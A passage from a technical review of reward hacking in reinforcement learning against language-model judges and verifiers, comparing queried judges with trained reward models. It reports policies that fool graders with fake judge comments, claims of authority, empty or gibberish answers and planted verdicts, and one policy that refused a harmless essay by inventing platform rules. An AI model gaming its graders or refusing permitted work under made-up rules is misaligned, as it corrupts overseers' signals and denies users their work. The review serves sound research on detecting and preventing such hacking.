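| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Correct answers | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
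| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Correct answers | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 4 points, about the size of the measurement error, at any stage of training. In the curves of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, the gold reward first rises and then falls. Under most of Wang's judges, stopping training early would not have captured a useful gain.

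The control, which rewards correct answers, is needed because a short training run might not improve a small model under any reward. On a larger set of 500 problems, it raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 9.6. So that policy could have improved, but the judges' rewards did not improve it. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its failure to improve under a judge is weak evidence against the judge. Its collapse under the weakest judges is better evidence that their rewards were at fault, because the policy ended about where it started when correct answers were rewarded.

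Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, so a developer could easily have mistaken these runs for progress. In one pairing, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on sampled answers to the held-out problems rose by 23 points in 50 steps, while its greedy accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The rise in sampled accuracy is mostly sharpening, meaning the policy stopped making random slips on problems it could already solve. The same thing happened when the policy was rewarded for correct answers, so it isn't a sign of hacking.

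The wrong answers that the judge accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge scored its answer 0.82 out of 1. An AI agent sorted 220 accepted answers by their first mistake, and found a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread number in 28. The accepted answers showed no sign of padding. In most pairings, they were shorter than the wrong answers the judge rejected, so a check for excessive length would have found nothing.

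### A stronger policy and a debating partner

These were small models, and their judges replied with a single word. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used much stronger models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy against a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge wrote out its reasoning without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the share of eight separate verdicts that favoured the policy.

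The judge itself solved 66.7 percent of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent, then fell while the reward kept rising. So training against a queried judge did improve this policy, and the curve looks much more like the one Gao and colleagues found with trained reward models. When a program rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3 percent.

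The policy's methods became quite blatant. Its answers included claims of authority, assertions that problems were flawed, and fake comments from the judge or another participant. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained these fake comments. The judge's weights stayed fixed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, because the policy had learned to write answers that prompted less scrutiny.

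Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. In debate training, a generator writes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and the judge reads both before deciding. If the generator's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. One policy model plays both roles and learns from both, so the criticism can improve along with the solutions. This raised peak accuracy to 74.7 percent, which closes 45 percent of the gap between the ordinary judge and verified answers:

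(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

The gain is only about 2 percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than the fact that, with debate, accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. On a task with no answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one whose training must be stopped at the right moment. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the generator and the team used a learning rate four times lower.

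The critic can also hack the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, instructions had little lasting influence on the critic. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did so, as one would expect when its reward depends on the solution losing.

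Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than having it grade one at a time. When solutions had to use numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The task also favours debate because a critic can point to a definite mistake in a calculation. Kenton and colleagues note that on questions of value, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive.

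### Judge quality or the gap

Kenton and colleagues say reward hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang calls this the gap account and contrasts it with a judge account, in which the quality of the judge matters and the strength of the policy does not. If the gap account is right, a judge that is safe today becomes unsafe as policies improve, so developers have to keep upgrading it. A good enough judge should stay useful for longer if the judge account is right.

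The evidence from Gemini does not distinguish between the two accounts, because weakening the judge both lowers its quality and increases the policy's advantage over it. When the team weakened the judge further by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy hacked it faster. Adding a turn in which the generator answered the critic made up for much of the loss.

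Wang's pairings were an attempt to pull them apart. They measure judge quality by AUC, the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The gap compares that with the policy's ability:

gap = log-odds of the judge's AUC − log-odds of the policy's accuracy

The 0.5B policy fooled the 3B Qwen judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy fooled the 7B judge, by the measure that Wang had chosen in advance. The gap account predicts that the 3B judge would take at least as long to fool, because it had the larger lead over its policy. For that pair, the AUC was 0.844 and the accuracy 0.33, which gives a gap of 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40 in the judge's favour, compared with 1.49 for the other pair. The 7B judge was the better judge, and that seems to have mattered more than its smaller lead.

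Wang also measured how deep the hacking went, as the share of initially rejected kinds of wrong answer that the judge ended up accepting:

depth = (final false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

Across the 12 pairings, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap. Only the first correlation was clearly different from zero. Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less deeply. Across families, size predicted depth poorly. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo 2.

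This favours the judge account but does not settle the question. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC rescaled and shifted by one of two constants, so the two measures rise and fall together. The difference between their correlations was not statistically clear. Comparing the two policies under the same judge gave mixed results, which depended on where Wang set the threshold for being fooled.

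Almost all of Wang's judges were also at least as large as the policy, while the claim about Gemini concerns weaker judges. Wang's one smaller judge, with 0.6 billion parameters to the policy's 1.5 billion, showed no sign of a gap effect, but it solved the problems about as well as the policy did and came from a different model generation. The two studies therefore mostly cover different situations, and each account could hold in its own. A better test would keep one judge fixed and train a series of policies against it, from much weaker to much stronger than the judge.

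AUC is also limited as a safety measure because it describes only how the judge handles answers that the starting policy already writes. For example, the judge that accepted Zhao and colleagues' empty openings was very good at grading ordinary answers.

### Which flaws a policy finds

A judge may accept many kinds of bad answer, and a policy usually exploits only one or two of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one comes first. Training can only reinforce an answer that the policy writes and the judge accepts, so they multiply the two rates:

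exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

The result is the number of rewarded examples of the pattern that one can expect in each step at the start of training.

One of their runs provides a good example. The policy wrote 256 answers per step. The judge accepted 90 percent of answers that merely asserted that a proof existed, and 61 percent of answers that merely appealed to an advanced method. Someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the former. But the policy promised a proof in just 0.59 percent of its answers and made the appeal to a method in 2.13 percent:

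| Pattern | Share of answers | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts that a proof exists | 0.0059 | 0.90 | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 |
| Appeals to an advanced method | 0.0213 | 0.61 | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 |

The policy began exploiting the appeal to a method at step 60. Lyu and colleagues had recorded a prediction of this exploit before training. They had also predicted its timing, using a rule of thumb from earlier runs that puts the onset at roughly step 280 / exposure. That gives about step 84 here, with a wide margin of error that included step 60. The rule makes sense if a pattern needs a few hundred rewarded examples before it increases rapidly.

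The researchers tested the idea with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges that had the reference answers, and 14 known patterns of empty or evasive answers. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untouched policy fit any of these patterns, so before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on examples that contained each pattern at a rate of 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent. They rotated the rates between runs so that a pattern that was rare in one run was common in another, while the judge's reaction to it stayed the same.

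The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern that came first was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the policy writes it. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in 6 runs, and the one the policy wrote most often came first in only 2. In five runs, the pattern that came first led on neither rate. The false-positive rate alone (AUC 0.937) was nearly as good as exposure (AUC 0.974) at predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. Testing the judge by itself can therefore find dangerous flaws, but it doesn't reliably show which one to fix first.

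About a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in those runs were seeded, which is far from normal practice. In six further runs, the team seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose the patterns so that exposure and one of the simpler measures would predict different winners. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

The difficulty of the questions also mattered. All the exploitation happened on problems that the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on problems that it solved five to seven times. GRPO's scoring explains much of this. With eight answers per question, of which the judge accepts a share q, the algorithm gives each accepted answer a weight, or advantage, of

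√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

On the hard problems, the judges accepted about 20 percent of answers early in training, so an accepted answer had a weight of about 1.9. On the easy ones, they accepted about 65 percent, and the weight was about 0.7. An empty answer that the judge accepts on a hard problem is often the only accepted answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, the group also contains several correct answers, and training reinforces the empty one less. This fits Zhou's bound, which also allows the most hacking where the policy is usually wrong. The pattern is a concern because developers tend to use judges on tasks that are hard to get right.

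Exposure measured at the start predicts only the first takeover. Once the appeal to a method, for example, appears in most of the policy's answers, the average acceptance in each group rises to about 61 percent, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often than that can still spread. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the other pattern, which had low starting exposure but higher acceptance, took over later.

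Blocking one flaw can also lead optimization to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, using a rule to reject one pattern in each. When they blocked the pattern that had dominated before, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. The original pattern dominated again when they instead blocked a different pattern, the one with the highest false-positive rate.

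Exposure probably also explains why the hacks in these studies look so different. Wang's policies had learned from 2,000 worked solutions and nearly always wrote one, so the hack closest to their usual output was a neat solution with a mistake that the judge would accept. Zhao and colleagues' policy had no such fine-tuning, and it must have written a bare opening often enough for the judge to reward it. This explanation is a guess, because neither study measured how often its policies produced these outputs at the start. The exposure score comes from one small policy and maths problems with integer answers, and it works only for patterns that someone has thought to list.

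### Features that accompany good answers

How often a policy writes a pattern can change during training, even before the judge's bias has much effect. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by giving a judge biases of their own choosing. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, as two judges. One grades an answer against a rubric. The other only checks whether the answer has a certain feature. The reward is

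reward = rubric grade + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

With a real judge, nobody can see how much of a score comes from bias. Here the bias is separate from the rubric grade, so the researchers could see the grade stall or fall as the total score kept rising. The rubric grade still comes from a model, Qwen3.5, and carries whatever biases that model has, so it is a weaker gold standard than an answer key.

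The team trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks with four features each: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid format. They counted hacking as starting once the two scores had diverged and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio in the table compares good and bad answers from the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it is less common in good answers.

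| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Blessings | – | Not during the run |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
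| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Rigid format | – | Not during the run |

The second judge rewards every feature at the same rate, so differences in onset must come from the policy. Wang and colleagues call the speed of onset "discoverability" and link it to the odds ratio. If a feature tends to appear in good answers, rewarding good answers also makes the feature more common, and the bonus soon becomes the main cause of its growth. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, so the rubric grade discouraged it for hundreds of steps.

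Six cases are only weak evidence for this explanation. Two of them had nearly the same odds ratio (0.86 and 0.91), but hacking began at step 301 in one and step 91 in the other. The odds ratio also leaves out how common the feature was to begin with, which is half of the exposure score. However, the cases began hacking in the same order when the team changed the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0, although a larger bonus made hacking start earlier in all of them.

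Exploitability, in their terms, is how quickly the policy makes use of a bias after finding it. In almost every hacked run, use of the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The exception was the rigid format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When the team asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the rigid format 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent of the time. A policy can't fully exploit a preference for a feature it can't reliably produce, so a more capable policy might exploit the same bias much faster.

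A bonus that the policy discovered late did more harm than two it discovered early. The starting model scored 42.8 on health questions, and training on the rubric grade alone raised this to 47.4. Training with an added bonus for self-praise, which the policy discovered only at step 460, lowered the score to 36.1. With bonuses for particular words and for blessings, which it discovered within 100 steps, the scores were 44.4 and 43.2.

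### Dormant flaws

A judge's bias can therefore have no effect on training until the policy writes answers that trigger it. In Lyu and colleagues' control runs, a policy without seeded patterns trained for 300 steps against the most vulnerable of their main judges and never exploited it. In the three matching runs, seeded policies all exploited the same judge. The unseeded policy almost never wrote the answers that would have triggered the judge's flaws.

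A newer judge, the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rejected nearly all of the 14 patterns but accepted one empty answer on 84.7 percent of problems. Lyu and colleagues seeded that answer at only 0.3 percent and correctly predicted that the policy would not exploit it. The judge would have looked sound based on the rewards and results of that run.

Whether a flaw stays dormant depends partly on when training stops. Two of the biases in CHERRL's runs caused no hacking. Self-praise would have caused none either if the runs had ended at step 300, and a longer run might have activated the other two. New fine-tuning data can also lead the policy to exploit a dormant flaw, and in Lyu and colleagues' runs, patterns in about 3 percent of the examples were enough. Harder questions, a more capable policy, or a fix for the flaw the policy was exploiting before can have the same effect.

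A clean training run is thus evidence about a judge and a policy together. A team that reuses the judge with another policy cannot assume the same result, even if the judge's weights and scoring prompt are identical. The log of past scores will not help much either, because it contains only answers from earlier policies, and a dormant flaw affects answers that those policies rarely wrote.

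## Trained and untrained scorers compared

Exploitation depends on both the policy and the scorer, so a fair comparison has to train the same policy with each scorer. Few studies do this with a queried judge and a trained scorer. Most of the useful evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after it was fine-tuned to grade.

### Direct querying against a distilled reward model

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known comparison, on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 XS as the judge in both runs. In one run, it chose between pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model of the same size on its choices. In the other, it graded each new summary directly. Human raters preferred the directly graded policy to the starting policy 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the policy trained with the reward model. When raters compared the two trained policies with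 each other, they preferred the directly graded one's summary 60 percent of the time. That is fairly close to the 57 percent expected from the other two rates under the Bradley-Terry formula.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model lost information in distillation and then became outdated. But PaLM 2 XS also had a different task in each run, choosing between two summaries in one and grading a single summary in the other. It chose poorly, judging by its low agreement with people, so part of the gain may come from giving it an easier task. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

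"RLAIF vs. RLHF" also compared policies trained with reward models fitted to human labels and to AI labels, this time from the much larger PaLM 2 L. Raters preferred the human-label policy's summaries to the starting policy's 73 percent of the time, and the AI-label policy's 71 percent of the time. They split evenly when they compared the two policies' summaries directly. For helpful dialogue, the rates against the starting policy were 64 percent with human labels and 63 percent with AI labels. Raters judged 88 percent of the AI-label policy's replies harmless, compared with 76 percent of the human-label policy's.

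The main comparisons did not test direct querying against the human-label policy, but both were compared with the same starting policy. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to those results gives direct querying an estimated win rate over the human-label policy of about 51 percent on summaries and 52 percent on dialogue, which is practically a tie.

All of these numbers measure what raters preferred, not how biased the reward was. If raters prefer long answers and the scorer gives them higher scores, a policy that pads its answers will win. The AI-label and human-label policies both wrote longer answers than the starting policy. Both stayed ahead after the team adjusted for length, but on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither showed a meaningful improvement after the same adjustment.

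Equal win rates can also hide different faults. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the human-label policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author. The AI-label policy wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended with a question that the post had not asked. In a blind ranking of 70 examples, the two policies did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence, so these patterns may be due to chance. The models are also several generations old, so I would treat these results more as history than as a guide to current judges.

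### A more accurate verifier that was easier to fool

A verifier checks whether an answer matches a reference answer. Programs can do this for mathematics, but they reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the reference has π/4. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, therefore checked answers with a program first and used a language model to re-examine only those the program rejected.

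The language model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, used first without changes and then after fine-tuning on about 20,000 of its own written judgments, filtered to keep those that agreed with GPT-4o. Fine-tuning made it a better verifier by the usual measures. Among answers that the program had rejected, it recognized 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent, and 73 percent of those it accepted were correct, up from 68 percent.

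The team then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each version and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the gold reward. With the program alone, the policy's best average over six mathematics tests was 55.0. Adding the untrained verifier raised it to 57.3, compared with only 55.6 for the fine-tuned one. After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward jumped and the gold reward fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish. With the untrained verifier, the two rewards stayed close.

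Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers on fixed sets of worthless answers to 471 problems. The table shows the percentage of these answers that each verifier accepted. The last column is for xVerify-3B-Ia, which another team trained to give its verdict without writing out its reasoning.

| Kind of worthless answer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | xVerify-3B-Ia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 21.7 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
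| Claim to be correct, with no working | 25.5 | 27.6 | 1.1 |
| Symbols only | 23.6 | 29.5 | 0.2 |
| Gibberish | 20.8 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Verdict wrapped in web formatting | 13.6 | 15.5 | 0.6 |
| Planted grader's verdict | 5.3 | 16.1 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning raised five of these six rates. It halved the rate for gibberish, but gibberish was still one of the two main exploits in training. The untrained verifier was also easy to fool, accepting nearly a quarter of the answers made of symbols. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit it. A related explanation, based on the exposure score, is that the policy rarely wrote the answers this verifier would have accepted.

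Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller policy that they had first fine-tuned on data that included the worthless answers. They used each verifier to train the same starting policies on the same hard problems. The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the untrained one in only one of three, even though the fine-tuned verifier judged the policy's ordinary answers more accurately (0.979 against 0.933).

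The fine-tuned verifier was exploited in all three of its runs and the untrained one in one of three. With four exploited runs out of six, that split would occur by chance one time in five if the two verifiers were equally exploitable. The acceptance rates are stronger evidence because they cover 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone opening brace on 63 percent of them, and the untrained one on 13 percent.

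Neither study isolates the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the question and the two answers, while the untrained verifier's included only the answers. Lyu and colleagues kept this difference when they reproduced the experiment. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its acceptance of empty answers fell from 22.1 to 6.1 percent on a set of high-school mathematics problems, and from 12.8 to 0.7 percent on GSM8K. The prompt might therefore explain much of the apparent damage from fine-tuning. Running both verifiers with both prompts would separate the two effects.

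The two studies do establish that a scorer's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how safe it is to use in training. Across Lyu and colleagues' four main judges, low accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance (an AUC of 0.379, where chance is 0.5). With only four judges, this is not evidence that accuracy makes a judge unsafe.

### Verifiers that resisted

A fine-tuned verifier is not always exploitable. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B-Ia in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold reward to the end. Lyu and colleagues used a smaller version with 0.5 billion parameters, and no policy exploited it. Both versions take the question as input, so including the question doesn't by itself make a verifier easy to exploit.

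Huang and colleagues give two possible reasons for this robustness. The verifier writes no reasoning that a manipulative answer could steer, and training on verdicts without reasoning may teach it to ignore surface features. The second reason looks stronger, because the 72-billion-parameter judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiments also replied with only yes or no, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. But xVerify is a separate model with its own training data, so its success doesn't show which part of its training was responsible.

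Zhao and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first is the model without further training. Another team fine-tuned the second on 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had marked right or wrong. For the third, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of a known failure to that training data. To make these examples, they had GPT-4o mini solve problems step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually states a plan without solving anything, and labelled it wrong.

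| Version of the 7B judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned with the added failures | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The worst case is the highest rate for any single empty answer on any of the five question sets. Agreement is corrected for chance.

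Most of the improvement came before the failure examples were added to the training data, although the prompt also changed between the untrained and fine-tuned versions and may account for some of it. Adding the examples then removed nearly all the remaining errors without making the judge noticeably worse at ordinary grading. The examples contained none of the test phrases and were all sentences, yet the retrained judge also rejected bare punctuation marks.

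The labels came from the same 72B model whose scores had caused the collapse into empty openings, yet the student trained on them rejected nearly all the empty answers. A flaw in the labelling model evidently doesn't have to pass to a model trained on its labels. This is probably because the 160,000 answers were mostly real attempts at the questions, which the 72B model grades well. If empty answers are rare in the data, the student has few wrong labels to learn from.

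This is good evidence that retraining can repair a known flaw, but Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the repaired judge. A policy would try many answers that are not in the test. New variants are easy to find. The team searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the known phrases, and GPT-4o accepted one of the texts they found on half of the GSM8K problems. Testing on empty answers also doesn't show whether the repaired judge would reject the fluent wrong solutions that fooled the judges in Wang's experiments.

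Fine-tuning on a stronger model's verdicts went badly in one study and well in another. Huang and colleagues used 20,000 examples with written reasoning, while the fine-tuned versions of the 7B judge were trained on at least 160,000 verdicts without reasoning. The base models and prompts also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

### Judges trained to reason like a stronger model

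All these verifiers had a reference answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests without one, so the scorer had to judge quality. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b replaced human labellers, much as a large reward model did for Gao and colleagues. It graded about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on the grades.

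Some of these judges learned to output a grade directly, so they closely resemble a reward model trained on AI labels. Others learned to reason before grading, first by imitating the reasoning gpt-oss-120b had written for each grade, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its grades. The team used the judges to train three small policies for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. In the table, agreement runs from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

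| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | How gpt-oss-120b scored the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, grades directly | 87.8 | Scores fell as training went on |
| Qwen3-14B, grades directly with rubrics | 89.7 | Scores fell as training went on |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons, trained on grades alone | 86.0 | Scores fell as training went on |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons, copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |
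| Qwen3-4B, reasons, not fine-tuned | – | Limited gains |

All the judges that graded directly led to reward hacking. Larger ones delayed it and allowed a higher peak. None of the four KL penalty strengths tested prevented it. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b improved agreement with that model but did not prevent hacking either. The rubric-aided judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the successful reasoning judge did, so agreement on a fixed set of answers again failed to predict the training outcome.

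The judge in the bottom row is the one here most like a queried judge. Its scores for the policies rose quickly, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for them improved little. On these measurements, fine-tuning a judge to copy a stronger model's reasoning looks like a clear success.

One prompt in Liu and colleagues' study asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. The policy built on Llama 3.1 8B refused, claiming that a platform rule forbade it to write text. It then added a false end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal, and wrote out invented rules that banned exactly what the user had requested. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rules as real, and it gave the refusal 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

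The scoring prompt already included an instruction to treat manipulative answers as very poor. The team rewrote it several times to target this trick, but this didn't work.

The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares two answers to the same prompt. GPT-4.1 preferred its creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time, which placed it above several frontier models of 2025, but it scored only 39.1 percent on difficult technical prompts. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on technical prompts. That policy inserted extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. Policies built on the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the starting policy mattered too.

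### Errors that judges share

Comparing the training reward with a gold reward can fail to reveal hacking when both come from language models. Suppose that

training score = quality + shared error + the training judge's own error

gold score = quality + shared error + the gold judge's own error

Subtracting one judge's score from the other's cancels the error they share, along with the quality they both measure. The gap therefore grows when a policy exploits errors specific to the training judge, but a policy that exploits shared errors raises both scores together. With the judges that graded directly, the gap grew and made the hacking visible. With the reasoning judges that had copied gpt-oss-120b, both scores rose while the answers became useless.

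Copying the reasoning seems to have made the two judges' errors more alike, because reasoning judges that learned only from the grades did not produce policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. Unlike the judges that copied reasoning, the 7B judge learned from Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts and did not pick up its bias toward empty answers. This may be because a written argument teaches a way of judging that also applies to answers outside the training data, while a verdict teaches only about one answer. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to test this explanation.

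GPT-4.1 is harder to explain, because it was not used to train the judges or the policies. It comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share weaknesses from similar training data. Both may also be poor at distinguishing text written by the policy from genuine instructions, which would be a more general problem.

Zhao and colleagues' tests with empty answers show that models from different companies share some flaws. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B accepted an offer to solve the problem step by step as an answer 90.8 percent of the time, Llama 3 70B 86.6 percent, GPT-4o 53.6 percent, o1 37.3 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet 6.4 percent. The order changes with the answer and the subject. On the high-school mathematics problems, Claude accepted a blank space about twice as often as GPT-4o and nearly seven times as often as o1. A second judge from another company would therefore catch some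 of these answers, but Zhou's panel of judges from three model families showed that it would not catch every shared error.

Shared errors weaken several of the results above. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o supplied both the verifier's fine-tuning labels and the gold reward. GPT-4o exposed the hacking they found, but it could not have exposed an error that it had passed on to the verifier. Human readers are useful because they make different mistakes. They may miss a subtle flaw in a long argument, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed flaws in code, but few would give full marks to a refusal to write a harmless essay.

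### The comparison that is missing

None of the studies covered here compares the biases of a queried judge with those of a reward model fitted to real human labels while holding the base model, data and optimization fixed. Lee and colleagues came closest. They had human labels, a reward model and a judge of the same size, and policies with the same starting point, but they did not compare the two policies head-to-head or measure any bias other than length.

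A full test would use three copies of one instruction-tuned model. Researchers would prompt the first to grade answers, train the second on human labels for a set of answer pairs, and train the third on the model's own choices for the same pairs. The third copy is needed because replacing a reward model trained on human labels with a prompted judge changes both the source of the judgments and whether the scorer is trained. Comparing the first and third copies would show the effect of training, although researchers would have to allow for the difference between grading answers and choosing between them. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of using human judgments instead of the model's own.

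The team would use each copy to train the same starting policy several times. They would compare the resulting policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, so that none looked safer merely because it had changed less. They would also test each scorer on matched answers that differ only in one feature, such as padding or flattery. People who had not supplied the labels would judge the final answers. Public datasets, including the two that Lee and colleagues used, already contain the necessary human labels, so the main costs would be the training runs and the final human judgments.

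## Finding a bias in the reward

Auditing a scorer takes far less compute than the full comparison just described, because it doesn't require training a policy. The choice of methods depends on what the auditor can see.

### What an auditor can inspect

| | Trained reward model | Queried judge, public weights | Queried judge, company's interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | The set behind the fitting | Rarely any from the judge's earlier training | None |
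| Labelling instructions | Yes, if the developer kept them | Rarely | No |
| Scoring prompt | Usually none | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and internal activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scores | For any answer | For any answer, with the probability of each grade | For any answer, at a price per query, often without the probabilities |
| Written reasons | None | On request | On request, sometimes only as a summary |
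| Model version | A fixed file | A fixed file | A name that the company controls |

The first column describes a developer auditing its own reward model. Someone who downloads a public one has the weights but may not have the labels. Even the developer has incomplete information. Christian and colleagues found that a reward model inherits leanings from its base model, and the labels don't record those leanings. The developer usually has no more access to the base model's pretraining data than a developer who queries a judge.

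Researchers who can use the judge only through a company's interface can't inspect its weights or freeze it. If the company updates the model under the same name, an audit from March may not describe the judge that supplies rewards in June, and nobody outside the company can repeat the audit on the earlier version.

### Describing the preference data

The regression that Sharma and colleagues ran on preference labels needed a list of 23 features chosen in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, get the list from the data in three steps:

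1. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning, and the team subtracts one answer's vector from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks vectors down into a few recurring parts, then learns 32 features from these differences. About four are active in any one pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team drops any feature whose description doesn't match its values.
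3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The first two steps don't use the labels, so they show which preferences a dataset could reveal. If both answers in every pair were equally confident, no amount of labelling would reveal a preference for confidence.

Across seven datasets, the features had about two thirds of the above-chance predictive power of reward models fine-tuned on the same data. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points.

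These are correlations, and some are easy to misread. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75 percent of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues think these answers did worse because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so their results can't show whether annotators reward confident errors on those.

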